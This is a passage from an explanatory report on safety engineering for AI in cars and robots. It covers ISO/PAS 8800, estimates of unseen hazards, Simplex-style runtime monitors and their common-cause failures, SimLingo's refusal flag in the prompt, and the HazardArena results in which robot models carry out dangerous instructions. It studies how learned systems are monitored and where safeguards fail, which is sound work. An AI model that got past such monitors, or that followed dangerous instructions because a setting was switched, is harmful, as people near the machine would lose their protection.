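### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, to be used with the two older standards. It covers much the same steps as AMLAS, from requirements and data to tests in the vehicle. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers trace each safety requirement to requirements on the data and back, analyse the model and data sets for weaknesses, and monitor the AI system in use. A modified system needs approval again before it returns to the road. Not every AI component needs all three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, uses only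 ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors.

Abbaspour and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 to software that detects whether a car is on a motorway. They require the software to combine satellite positioning, cameras and radar, and to calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must start alerting the driver and slowing down within a tenth of a second. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

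If each score counts as a classification, the last two limits differ by a factor of 1,800. Five scores a second for ten hours makes 180,000 scores, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows one. Even the stricter limit is not enough by itself to meet the example target for the whole car, which is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the car would meet the target only if no more than one error in 1,000 caused an undesired event.

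The confidence score helps when it is low, but in the motorway case the software may be wrong and still give a high score, because cameras and radar would detect many of the same things on a motorway-like road as on a motorway. In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says that machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly the unusual situations where a car most needs to request help.

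ISO/PAS 8800 also fits some kinds of AI better than others. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in cars and finds that the existing solutions under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for them. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment.

### Estimating what is still missing

The last step of the SOTIF loop asks for something that sounds impossible, an estimate of how often the system will meet situations nobody has listed. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on a problem of this form at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate needs only a count:

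chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

Suppose the hospital logs 2,000 encounters between its cart and people or objects, and sorts them into kinds. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is that 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%, of the next encounters will be of a kind not yet in the log.

This works because any one of the 2,000 encounters, had it come last, would have been a surprise only if no other encounter in the log was of the same kind. That is true of 40 of them.

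Most new kinds of encounter will be harmless, like the clown, so the 2% is not the chance of an accident. The 2% also depends on how finely the staff sort encounters. If they put everyone on the floor into one kind, they will count fewer kinds seen only once than if they separate people by clothing and lighting. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44 categories, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. A team could get a reassuring estimate by merging categories, so the safety case should fix them before anyone counts.

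Pal and colleagues extend the idea from categories never seen to categories seen too rarely to train on. Their main result is that about 95% of the probability lies in categories with fewer than five examples, both for the motion-sensor data, which they sorted into still finer categories, and for 275 hospital admissions. They calculated this figure from observed frequencies, which give unseen categories a probability of zero, so it is not a Good-Turing estimate, although the abstract presents it as one.

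The estimate also assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. The events in the motion-sensor data are not independent, because each five-second recording overlaps the next by half. A hospital's log would have the same problem if it recorded one fallen patient ten times as the cart approached. Conditions would change if the hospital opened a children's ward, so a log from the old wards would contain no evidence about toys on the floor. Retraining the model undermines this estimate less than it undermines a measured miss rate, provided that the log classifies events by what the cart met and not by what the model got wrong.

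### When the rare events do not run out

Koopman's 2018 talk includes a simple calculation that shows why finding and fixing problems may not be enough. In both cases below, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
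| Kinds met during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing them | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second case, the developers find and fix about 1,000 dangerous problems, and the car is only 1% safer. Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution. Each rare event adds little risk, but there are so many that together they account for most of it. Koopman and Wagner write that if SOTIF's triggering conditions have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards in area 3 might cost more than any developer can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

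The numbers are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide about the real world. The Good-Turing estimate offers a way to find out whether the real distribution has a heavy tail. After 100 million miles, the developers would have met about 100 surprises in either case. With 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 of those would be of kinds seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 37%. With 100,000 kinds, nearly all of them would be of kinds seen only once, and the estimate is close to 100%. The estimate therefore still works when the tail is heavy, and it can warn the developers early that the plan of fixing whatever testing reveals will fail.

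In the 2026 essay, Koopman is more definite, and thinks the problem will probably not be solved in the foreseeable future. One reason is that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian leaning on a fixed pole, or a construction worker about to turn the sign to "slow". Another reason is that retraining may not work even for a known case. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses.

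One response is UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in April 2020. It is built around a safety case for the whole product and ties field measurements to that case. Koopman and Wagner explain that these measurements, called safety performance indicators, cover near misses and other early warning signs as well as accidents. For example, the hospital might check the claim that the cart stops before it reaches anyone by counting how often the bumper switch has to cut the motor. If the count rises above the expected level, the claim is wrong, and the hospital may learn this before anyone is badly hurt.

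Koopman and Wagner would let developers deploy a car on a reasonable expectation of safety if they commit to reducing the remaining uncertainty afterwards. They warn against using this as an excuse for low initial standards. Their approach accepts that area 3 will still contain dangerous conditions on the first day, so the public carries some of the risk of discovering them.

### Claims of completeness

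*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) studies a car that can swerve or drift around an obstacle when braking is not enough. It combines the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with STPA and adds a state model, a diagram of the modes the system can be in and the events that move it between them. The six states run from normal driving, through an imminent collision, to either recovery or a failed manoeuvre and the response afterwards. The paper reports "100%" coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and test conditions.

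From this they generated tests in which a truck blocks the road at a T-junction. A planning program searched for a path past the truck in 1,880 simulations:

- 25 covered speed and time to collision on a coarse grid.
- 1,165 covered the same two quantities on a fine grid, with full grip.
- 430 varied speed and grip, with one second to collision.
- 260 varied time to collision and grip, at 50 km/h.

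On the fine grid, steering avoided the collision in 81% of cells and braking alone in 45%. Steering also halved the average impact speed, from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. Only 22 cells had a middle outcome, where the car could not avoid the truck but could hit it less hard. The coarse grid misplaced the boundary between success and failure by up to half a second, which is a good reason to test on a fine grid.

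Grip strongly affects whether braking alone can prevent a collision. Braking is enough only if the time to collision is longer than v ÷ (2μg), where v is the speed, μ the grip and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, that is about 0.7 seconds with full grip (μ = 1) and 2.4 seconds with a grip of 0.3.

Every cell in the grid counts equally, however rarely it occurs, so the percentages don't reflect how often these outcomes would occur on the road. The statement in the text that braking alone avoids no collisions above about 56 km/h is also inconsistent with a table that gives 18% for speeds from 57 to 72 km/h. Only the table's figures produce the overall 45%.

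Coverage of test conditions refers to the 1,165 feasible combinations of speed and time, all with one level of grip and one truck speed. Coverage of hazards and unsafe actions is complete "by construction" because the tests came from the analysts' own list. That list includes swerving when there is no hazard, but Arab and colleagues assumed in their simulations that perception worked, so the results could not show how often a learned detector would cause such a swerve. In SOTIF terms, they mapped the border between areas 1 and 2 very precisely. They acknowledge that unknown hazardous states may exist, but they did not search for any in their tests.

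In *Complete Safety Analysis of Known and Unknown Scenarios in Autonomous Vehicles*, Haixia, Li and colleagues (2022) use STPA with a model of the driving environment, and say that an ideal control structure should include all causes of failure. They also call the meaning of "all" one of the central challenges, which is a large reservation for an analysis described as complete. In *AV-SLAF*, Lyu, Kou and colleagues (2025) claim only a "more complete view". They combined STPA with a tree of causes to study driverless vehicles in a port, and found 84 pairs, each consisting of a performance limitation and a triggering condition.

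A better diagram or a longer list cannot prove that nothing is missing. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) distinguishes knowing too little about something in a model from not knowing that it exists at all, and argues that the second can never be ruled out for an autonomous system in an open environment. A claim of completeness can still be tested, because if it is true, no new kinds of dangerous condition will turn up. The port could freeze the list of 84 pairs, run the vehicles under supervision for a month, and count the incidents that match no pair on the list.

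## Monitors, fallbacks and safe states

Even if engineers can't list every circumstance that will mislead a learned model, they can limit what the machine does when the model is wrong. The model proposes a command, and a simpler mechanism that engineers have verified, called a runtime monitor, controls whether the command reaches the motors. For the warehouse cart, the monitor could be a short program that applies the brakes whenever the cart gets too close to something, regardless of the model's command. If that program works, engineers don't need to know why the model failed to stop the cart.

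### Using simplicity to control complexity

The best-known form of this design is the Simplex architecture. Sha explains its principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), using list sorting as an example. In the example, engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They run the fast one first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The verified program then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

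With a physical machine, engineers often can't check whether a command is the right one. Sha's answer is that they don't have to. A doubtful command is safe to carry out if the simple controller can still keep the machine stable afterwards. A Simplex system therefore repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The high-performance controller, here the cart's learned model, proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out what state the command would put the machine in.
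3. If the verified fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It adds that the decision module can return control to the learned controller once the machine is safe and stable.

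The design depends on knowing which states the fallback can still recover from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all the safety limits, and recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is admissible, but the state isn't recoverable. Both of SMIRK's simulated collisions also began in admissible states that weren't recoverable.

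Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one that uses control rules developed for the 747. Those rules had been in service for more than 25 years. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the simpler one can handle.

This arrangement gets around one of the main difficulties with learned components. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the protective mechanism again when somebody changes the controller it protects against. The warehouse could retrain the cart's model every week, and the argument that the brakes will override it would still hold.

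### When the cart has to brake

For a cart driving towards a person who is standing still, a short formula gives the edge of the recoverable region. The cart travels v·t before the brakes take effect, where v is its speed and t the reaction time. It then travels v²/(2a) while slowing down at a rate of a. The decision module has to switch to the brakes when the gap falls to:

switching distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

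With a reaction time of half a second, and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one, the distances are:

| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.75 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 3 m |
| 3 m/s | 3.75 m | 6 m |

Engineers have to calculate the braking distance from the lowest deceleration they expect. If they assumed a dry floor, a cart travelling at 2 metres a second would start braking 2 metres from the person. On a wet floor, it would still be moving at about 1.4 metres a second when it reached the person. Engineers must also allow for the time between checks. A module that checks the gap ten times a second should switch 0.2 metres earlier at that speed, because the cart could travel that far before the next check.

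The fallback can be gentler than full braking. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change a command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe. With a gap of 0.75 metres on a dry floor, a filter could limit the cart to 1 metre a second and lower that limit as the gap shrank. This avoids the jerky motion caused by switching control rapidly between the model and the brakes.

The recoverable region is easy to work out for a cart on a flat floor, but engineers may know it only roughly for a machine with many joints or changing loads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this uncertainty as a constraint on any safe switching rule. With a rough estimate, engineers have to leave a wide margin, so the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to. Some designs reduce this caution by providing several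 fallback controllers instead of one.

### Robot arms and fighter aircraft

The braking formula assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the cart at 1.6 metres a second would cover another 2.4 metres in the 1.5 seconds the cart needs to stop from 2 metres a second on a dry floor. Factories allow for this around robot arms with a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which a safety system measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the arm before the two can meet. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The arm travels 0.25 metres in that time and the person walks 0.64 metres, so the system has to trigger the stop when they are 0.89 metres apart. Engineers then add allowances for errors in the measured positions and for a hand that reaches past the sensor.

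Conventional parts can make stopping very reliable. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, from the manual for a robot arm, lists a failure rate of 1.78 in ten million per hour, or about one failure in 5.6 million hours. That figure covers only stopping after a stop command, and the system also needs something to detect the person. If ten people an hour passed a camera and its model missed one in a thousand, it would miss someone every 100 hours on average.

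Runtime assurance is the general term in aviation for these designs, and the standard ASTM F3269 covers it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

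The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began that manoeuvre now, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system takes over. It works the same way whether a human or a neural network is flying, and even if a human pilot is distracted or unconscious.

### What the monitor has to detect

Neither the F-16's system nor the braking formula has to recognise anything. The formula takes the gap, speed and deceleration as given. Engineers can allow for a bounded error. For example, if the measured gap may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, the cart brakes 0.1 metres earlier. But if the measurement comes from a camera model that hasn't detected the person, the measured gap might be 20 metres when the real gap is one, and no reasonable margin covers an error that large. The Simplex guarantee then holds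 only for people the model detects, and the safety case again depends on the miss rate.

Simplex was designed for untrusted controllers that act on trusted measurements. It suits the learned component that chooses the warehouse cart's commands, provided that a separate sensor measures the gap. It helps much less with the hospital's linen cart, where the learned component does the measuring.

One remedy is to add a second means of detecting people. Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together in:

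0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one demand in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats the other one as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability that both fail becomes:

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005, or five demands in a million

That is 500 times the figure for independent safeguards, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. To keep the total within about twice the independent figure, no more than one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause. Engineers couldn't confirm this by testing, because they would need to examine many thousands of failures and run about 10,000 demands to produce each failure.

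A camera-based monitor probably shares far more than 5% of its failures with the camera-based model it checks. Low sun can blind both cameras, and a pallet can hide a person from both if the cameras are side by side. Even models from different firms may have been trained on similar pictures, few of which show people on the floor. If each model misses one person in a thousand and half of those misses are shared, both miss about one in 2,000, so adding the second model only halves the number of people missed.

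Programs that share an operating system can also fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash the safety controller or the decision module, leaving the machine unprotected. To guard against such failures, Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

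Adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle helps more than adding a second camera. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) describes a robot sensor that uses sound, so neither glare nor a white gown against a white wall should affect it. It could still fail for the same reason as a camera, for example if a pallet blocks both light and sound. A laser scanner or a bumper switch could also be used. None of these sensors has to distinguish a person from a box if it is acceptable for the cart to stop for both.

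### Guards without learning

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard (2021) wrote argument templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems, on behalf of the UK's defence research laboratory. Their template for monitors allows machine learning in the sensor but not in the guards that check the sensor. The guards have to be more trustworthy than the sensor, and machine learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify. Conventional software also carries out the actions that follow a warning, such as slowing down or aborting the mission.

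They describe three types of guard, which for the warehouse cart might work like this:

| Guard | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the sensor can work in these conditions | A light meter shows that the aisle is too dark for the cameras |
| Health | Whether the model is in a doubtful state | Tiny changes to the picture change the model's answer |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs or outputs break fixed limits | The model reports a person moving at 50 metres a second |

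The light meter is simple and cheap, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Subtler checks bring back the old difficulties. For example, the paper discusses using a network trained to report its own confidence along with its answer as an environment guard. That guard also relies on machine learning, and the paper concedes that the confidence score is unlikely to differ enough from the model to serve as a monitor on its own.

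For the health guard, Bloomfield and colleagues consider a method that randomly alters the most influential parts of a picture and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. The method works with any model and needs no retraining, but a stable answer can still be wrong. A model that mistakes a person on the floor for a pile of sacks may keep doing so after every small change. They therefore say that this check can't identify unfamiliar surroundings and needs other guards beside it. A behaviour guard has a similar gap, because the model's output can swing wildly without leaving the permitted range.

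The template also requires an argument that the sensor and the guard won't fail together, as they might if both used the same data stream. In another of their examples, five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, and a majority vote detects 99.1%. If half of each sensor's misses instead occur in scenes where all five fail, the vote detects only about 95%.

### Live estimates of confidence

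Some researchers try to estimate how far to trust a model while it is running. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for the object detector in a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, colliding with a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to find the conditions that contribute to it, including fog, rain, poor light and speed. They then build a Bayesian network, a diagram of how one probability depends on others, which combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data. As the car drives, the network takes in live measurements and estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

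Unlike a fixed test score, this lets the car slow down or not drive at all when the estimate drops, for example in fog. If a separate instrument measures the fog, the estimate also uses information that the camera model lacks.

However, the estimate describes conditions, not the particular scene in front of the car. A person lying on the ground in good light would not lower the estimate unless the engineers had included posture among the conditions. The network's completeness therefore depends on how thoroughly the engineers searched for triggering conditions.

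Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use software to learn the boundaries of the operational design domain from simulation runs, and the example in their paper shows why people should review the results. One rule places any car above about 44 km/h outside the domain in certain light and visibility, but later rules bring some cars above 57 km/h back inside. In very heavy rain, those later rules include a visibility of 2,000 metres but exclude 3,000, if the fog values are in metres as in the paper's own table. A monitor using these rules could therefore let the car drive in poor visibility and stop it when visibility improves.

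Hand-written monitors can also contain errors. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", and one of the switching rules printed in their tutorial has its inequality the wrong way round. As printed, the rule would give control to the fallback in the middle of the safe region and return it to the untrusted controller near the edge, although the surrounding text describes the correct behaviour. The rule is short enough that a reviewer can find the mistake by trying two values.

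### When stopping does harm

A monitor can also be dangerous if it stops the machine too readily. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards as a possible objection to a monitor's safety case. SMIRK's input filter, for example, left real pedestrians unprotected when it rejected images of them.

The developers of the F-16's system put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot can switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less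 than 1.5 seconds remained in which a recovery was still possible.

Other machines need a different balance. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the aircraft with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, because a false alarm does little harm and people can usually take the stairs. Emergency braking in a car is closer to the aircraft, because ghost braking can also kill.

Standing still is a safe state for the warehouse cart in most of the building, but not in front of a fire exit. The fallback controller might therefore have to move the cart a few metres further before parking it, and each such exception complicates a controller that is meant to be simple.

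Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that interrupting a physical action midway can create new risks. For example, if a robot arm freezes while pouring hot metal, the metal keeps flowing. Gill-Lakhowal recommends choosing random moments during tests to withdraw a robot's permission to act, then comparing what it does with an approved exit plan.

Stopping some machines can be dangerous. Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics explains in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* (2026) that cutting the power usually makes a fixed robot arm safe, but makes a walking humanoid fall over. A 150-pound machine may injure someone more badly by falling than by continuing to walk. Its fallback must keep the robot balanced or lower it to the ground in a controlled way, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

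A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that fly such an aircraft in a circle through clear airspace, or move a spacecraft to a safe orbit. Circling is a good way to wait, but a person or program has to land the aircraft before its fuel runs out. If only the learned controller can do that, the fallback just delays the need to rely on it.

Bivans argues that safety systems assume the worst too often because they have so little information about the robot's surroundings and task, and proposes a middle layer that can slow, reroute or pause the robot before a full stop becomes necessary. This would prevent many needless stops. But judging how crowded a room is and what task the robot is doing takes much more perception than a distance sensor provides, and may require a learned component. It makes sense to add such a layer above a simple guard, but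 not to replace the guard with it.

### Should AI carry the safety function?

Some people in the robot industry want to keep AI strictly separate from safety functions. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) accepts AI for navigation and route planning, but not for deciding whether a 3,000-pound vehicle stops before it reaches a worker. It argues that this decision should follow defined logic that engineers can verify, and should work even when the navigation model is wrong. It also warns that AI safety systems behave unpredictably in unusual cases, so they offer no true fail-safe.

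This is good advice for a warehouse cart. The cart moves slowly, it can stop for anything in its way, and certified sensors can measure its distance from obstacles, so engineers can build a guard whose reliability doesn't depend on the learned model. But a separate guard covers only what it was designed to detect. The article describes a robot in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, after which 24 workers went to hospital. No collision sensor would have prevented that, because the danger was the can's contents.

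The rule is harder to apply where the machine can't stop for everything. A car on a city street constantly passes people so closely that a warehouse cart would stop. It has to distinguish a pedestrian about to step off the kerb from a signpost, and nobody has written a simple program that does this. Radar and laser scanners provide useful independent evidence that something is there, but they can't show what it is or where it is likely to go. If a car has to recognise pedestrians to be safe, and only a learned model can recognise them well enough, then AI already performs part of the safety function, even if the diagram shows otherwise.

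The chip company NVIDIA takes this view further in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* (2026), which argues that traditional safety no longer works once robots leave their cages, and calls AI-driven safety "the key". Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. NVIDIA's design adds cameras around the loading area and a learned model that tracks people. The system switches off the forklift's onboard protection while the forklift is inside the trailer and the model detects no workers in the area, and switches it back on when a worker enters.

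A short set of rules on a separate safety processor makes the decision, much as Sha would want. Another program checks for blocked cameras, poor lighting and unfamiliar images, and restores the onboard protection if it finds any. But the rules depend on the learned model's output, and the second program checks the same cameras. If the model misses a worker in a clear, well-lit image, both safeguards could fail. NVIDIA reports that the inspection body TÜV Rheinland inspected the concept, but gives no rate of missed workers. *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era*, a commentary on the launch from the trade fair Hannover Messe, stresses that NVIDIA is offering an architecture and tools, not a guarantee of safety.

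Whether AI should carry a safety function depends partly on whether it can only add protection or can also remove it. If a camera model can only add stops to those the forklift's onboard sensors already make, a worker it misses is as well protected as before NVIDIA installed the cameras. If the model can switch those sensors off, a worker it misses can lose the protection they provided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers walk into the loading area 1,000 times a year while the sensors are off, and the model misses one in a thousand of these entries. About once a year, a worker would then be near a forklift with its sensors off.

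The warehouse can avoid this by letting the forklift move slowly, though loading then takes longer. A driverless car has no older protection to switch back on, and it can't stop for every person on the pavement and still get down the street. Its makers need independent sensors to reduce missed detections, and they have to measure how many remain when all the sensors work together, because multiplying the separate failure rates would give too low a figure.

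## Robots that take open-ended instructions

The linen cart, SMIRK and the forklift each have one job, which engineers knew before they listed the hazards. Some robots have no fixed job. Users instruct them in ordinary words, and a vision-language-action model turns the words and the camera images directly into movements.

### From a sentence to a movement

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into three modules. The perception module converts images, words and readings from the robot's joints into numbers. The "brain", usually a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, combines these numbers and determines what the robot should do. The action module produces the movement. Some action modules divide each joint's range into small steps and choose among them as a language model chooses its next word. Others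 output positions or speeds as continuous numbers, which makes the motion smoother.

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, describe a model of this kind that drives a simulated car with one camera:

1. The software cuts the latest image into two tiles, and an image network converts each tile into 256 tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. The software adds the car's speed, the next points on the route and a prompt, which can contain an instruction.
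3. The language model writes a short comment on what the car should do next and why.
4. The model then outputs two sets of points. One gives the car's position every quarter of a second, and the other traces its path metre by metre.
5. Two conventional controllers turn the first set into acceleration and the second into steering.

SimLingo learned from examples to refuse dangerous instructions, and no written rule in these steps covers them. Renz and colleagues took recorded moments in the simulator and calculated what would happen if the car did something else, such as changing speed, mounting the pavement or driving at a traffic cone. They labelled each alternative as safe or unsafe. A flag in the prompt determines whether the model should follow every instruction or reject the unsafe ones, and training covered both settings equally.

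SimLingo's tests include dangerous instructions to check whether words affect the car's movements at all, because a model could correctly describe a red light while accelerating through it. With the flag set to follow everything, SimLingo carried out about 73% of the test instructions, compared with about a quarter for a version that had learned only the simulator's standard commands. Refusals also depend on this link between words and movement, since a verbal refusal doesn't protect anyone if the car still carries out the instruction.

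### A careful movement that does harm

Suppose the hospital buys a robot with arms, and a cleaner tells it, "Pour the rest of the bleach into that bucket." If the bucket contains water, this is ordinary cleaning. If it contains an acidic descaler, the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The robot makes the same movements in both cases and stays within its limits on force, speed and distance, so a monitor that checks those limits would not stop it.

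An FMEA might not reveal the danger either. The table for the arm would list failures such as dropping the bottle and missing the bucket, but the designers wanted the arm to pour accurately into the bucket.

A braking system such as SMIRK has only two main hazards, though they have countless causes. For the hospital's new robot, the list of hazards is open-ended too, because harm depends on what the objects are and what the instruction means. If a robot can put any of 2,000 objects in or on any other, that one job has about four million versions (2,000 × 1,999). Nearly all are harmless, but nobody has checked them all to find the ones that aren't.

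The losses in STPA haven't changed, and a few broad hazards, such as "the robot produces a toxic gas", would still cover everything, so the broad list is worth writing. Engineers can check whether a cart is too close to a person by measuring speed and distance. But to check whether a robot is about to produce a toxic gas, they need a system that can identify what is in the bucket and predict how it will react. For a robot with no fixed tasks, that system would probably have to be another learned model.

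### A safety case for SimLingo

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose a method called RAISE for building safety cases for vehicles that take instructions, and apply it to SimLingo. They start with the car industry's standard hazard-rating procedure and give SimLingo five functions:

- process the camera's information properly,
- reach the destination,
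- comment on the driving situation,
- "align the action space", which presumably means matching movements to words, and
- reject dangerous instructions.

They then consider what happens if each function goes wrong in nine scenarios: when the car is at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding its speed, slowing down, stopping or reversing.

The paper's main change to the procedure is to add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car carries out a harmless instruction. These are needed because a car that refused everything would never reach its destination. The results go into two argument patterns, which are templates with blanks to fill in. One is used to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both break the claim down by driving scenario. The top-level claim is that SimLingo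 is sufficiently safe to use in a setting that includes the CARLA driving simulator, a camera as the only sensor, and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

For a car, it is reasonable to use nine scenarios to support a claim about any sentence a passenger might say. Whatever the passenger says, SimLingo can output only a path and a speed, so every instruction ends in some combination of actions such as turning, speeding up and slowing down. Like the York researchers' guide words, the nine scenarios divide up a limited set of outputs rather than their endless causes.

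Each scenario still covers an unlimited number of situations. "Stop here" is safe beside a kerb and dangerous on a level crossing. "Follow that ambulance" could lead the car to speed up, overtake and cross a junction on red, although the instruction mentions none of those manoeuvres. Yu and colleagues recognise that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context, and conclude that instructions need explicit labels as safe or dangerous. But passengers will say things that aren't on any labelled list. To support the claim for intersections alone, a team would need to test a varied sample of dangerous instructions at many intersections and report how many the car refused. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions for later work.

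The evidence for the argument's lowest claims is weaker than the argument's structure. In RAISE, the analyst searches the system's documentation for evidence supporting each of these claims. For SimLingo, the obvious document is Renz and colleagues' paper, whose main results include no refusal rate. The 73% figure comes from tests with refusals switched off. In ordinary driving, SimLingo succeeded on about 67% of a benchmark's 220 short simulated routes. That beat earlier models but is weak evidence that a car is sufficiently safe.

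The argument also depends on the flag in the prompt. Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is in "action mode", which presumably means that the flag is set to reject unsafe instructions. With the opposite setting, the model should follow even an instruction to hit something. The safety case therefore needs evidence that neither a software fault nor a passenger's words can change the flag. Engineers can provide this evidence by conventional means, because the flag is an ordinary setting in a program.

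### Safe and unsafe twins

For a robot with arms, the equivalent of RAISE's nine scenarios would be a list of skills such as picking up, placing, inserting and pouring. This list would be much less useful, because whether pouring is dangerous depends on the liquid and the container. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether robot models take such details into account.

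Each dangerous task copies a harmless one but changes one object and the matching words. The room, the skill and the difficulty of the movement stay the same. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. The 51 scenarios cover seven categories of risk, which are based on the 2014 standard for service robots and a report from Google DeepMind.

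The twins are needed because a clumsy robot can look safe. If it drops a knife before handing it to a baby, it may have fumbled rather than refused. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each model's results on the dangerous task with its results on the harmless twin. They also record when the robot reaches a position from which harm is imminent, such as holding a battery over a drinking glass, even if it then fumbles.

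They tested four models on ten pairs of tasks in simulation, after training each on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions only. Averaged over the ten tasks, the results were:

| Model | Safe task completed | Dangerous task completed | Dangerous task brought to the brink |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

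The four models carried out dangerous instructions almost as often as harmless ones, and the most capable model did the most harm. Microwaving an egg was a partial exception, since all four completed the dangerous version much less often than the safe one (7% against 18% for π0). That could be because the object was awkward to handle rather than because the models were cautious.

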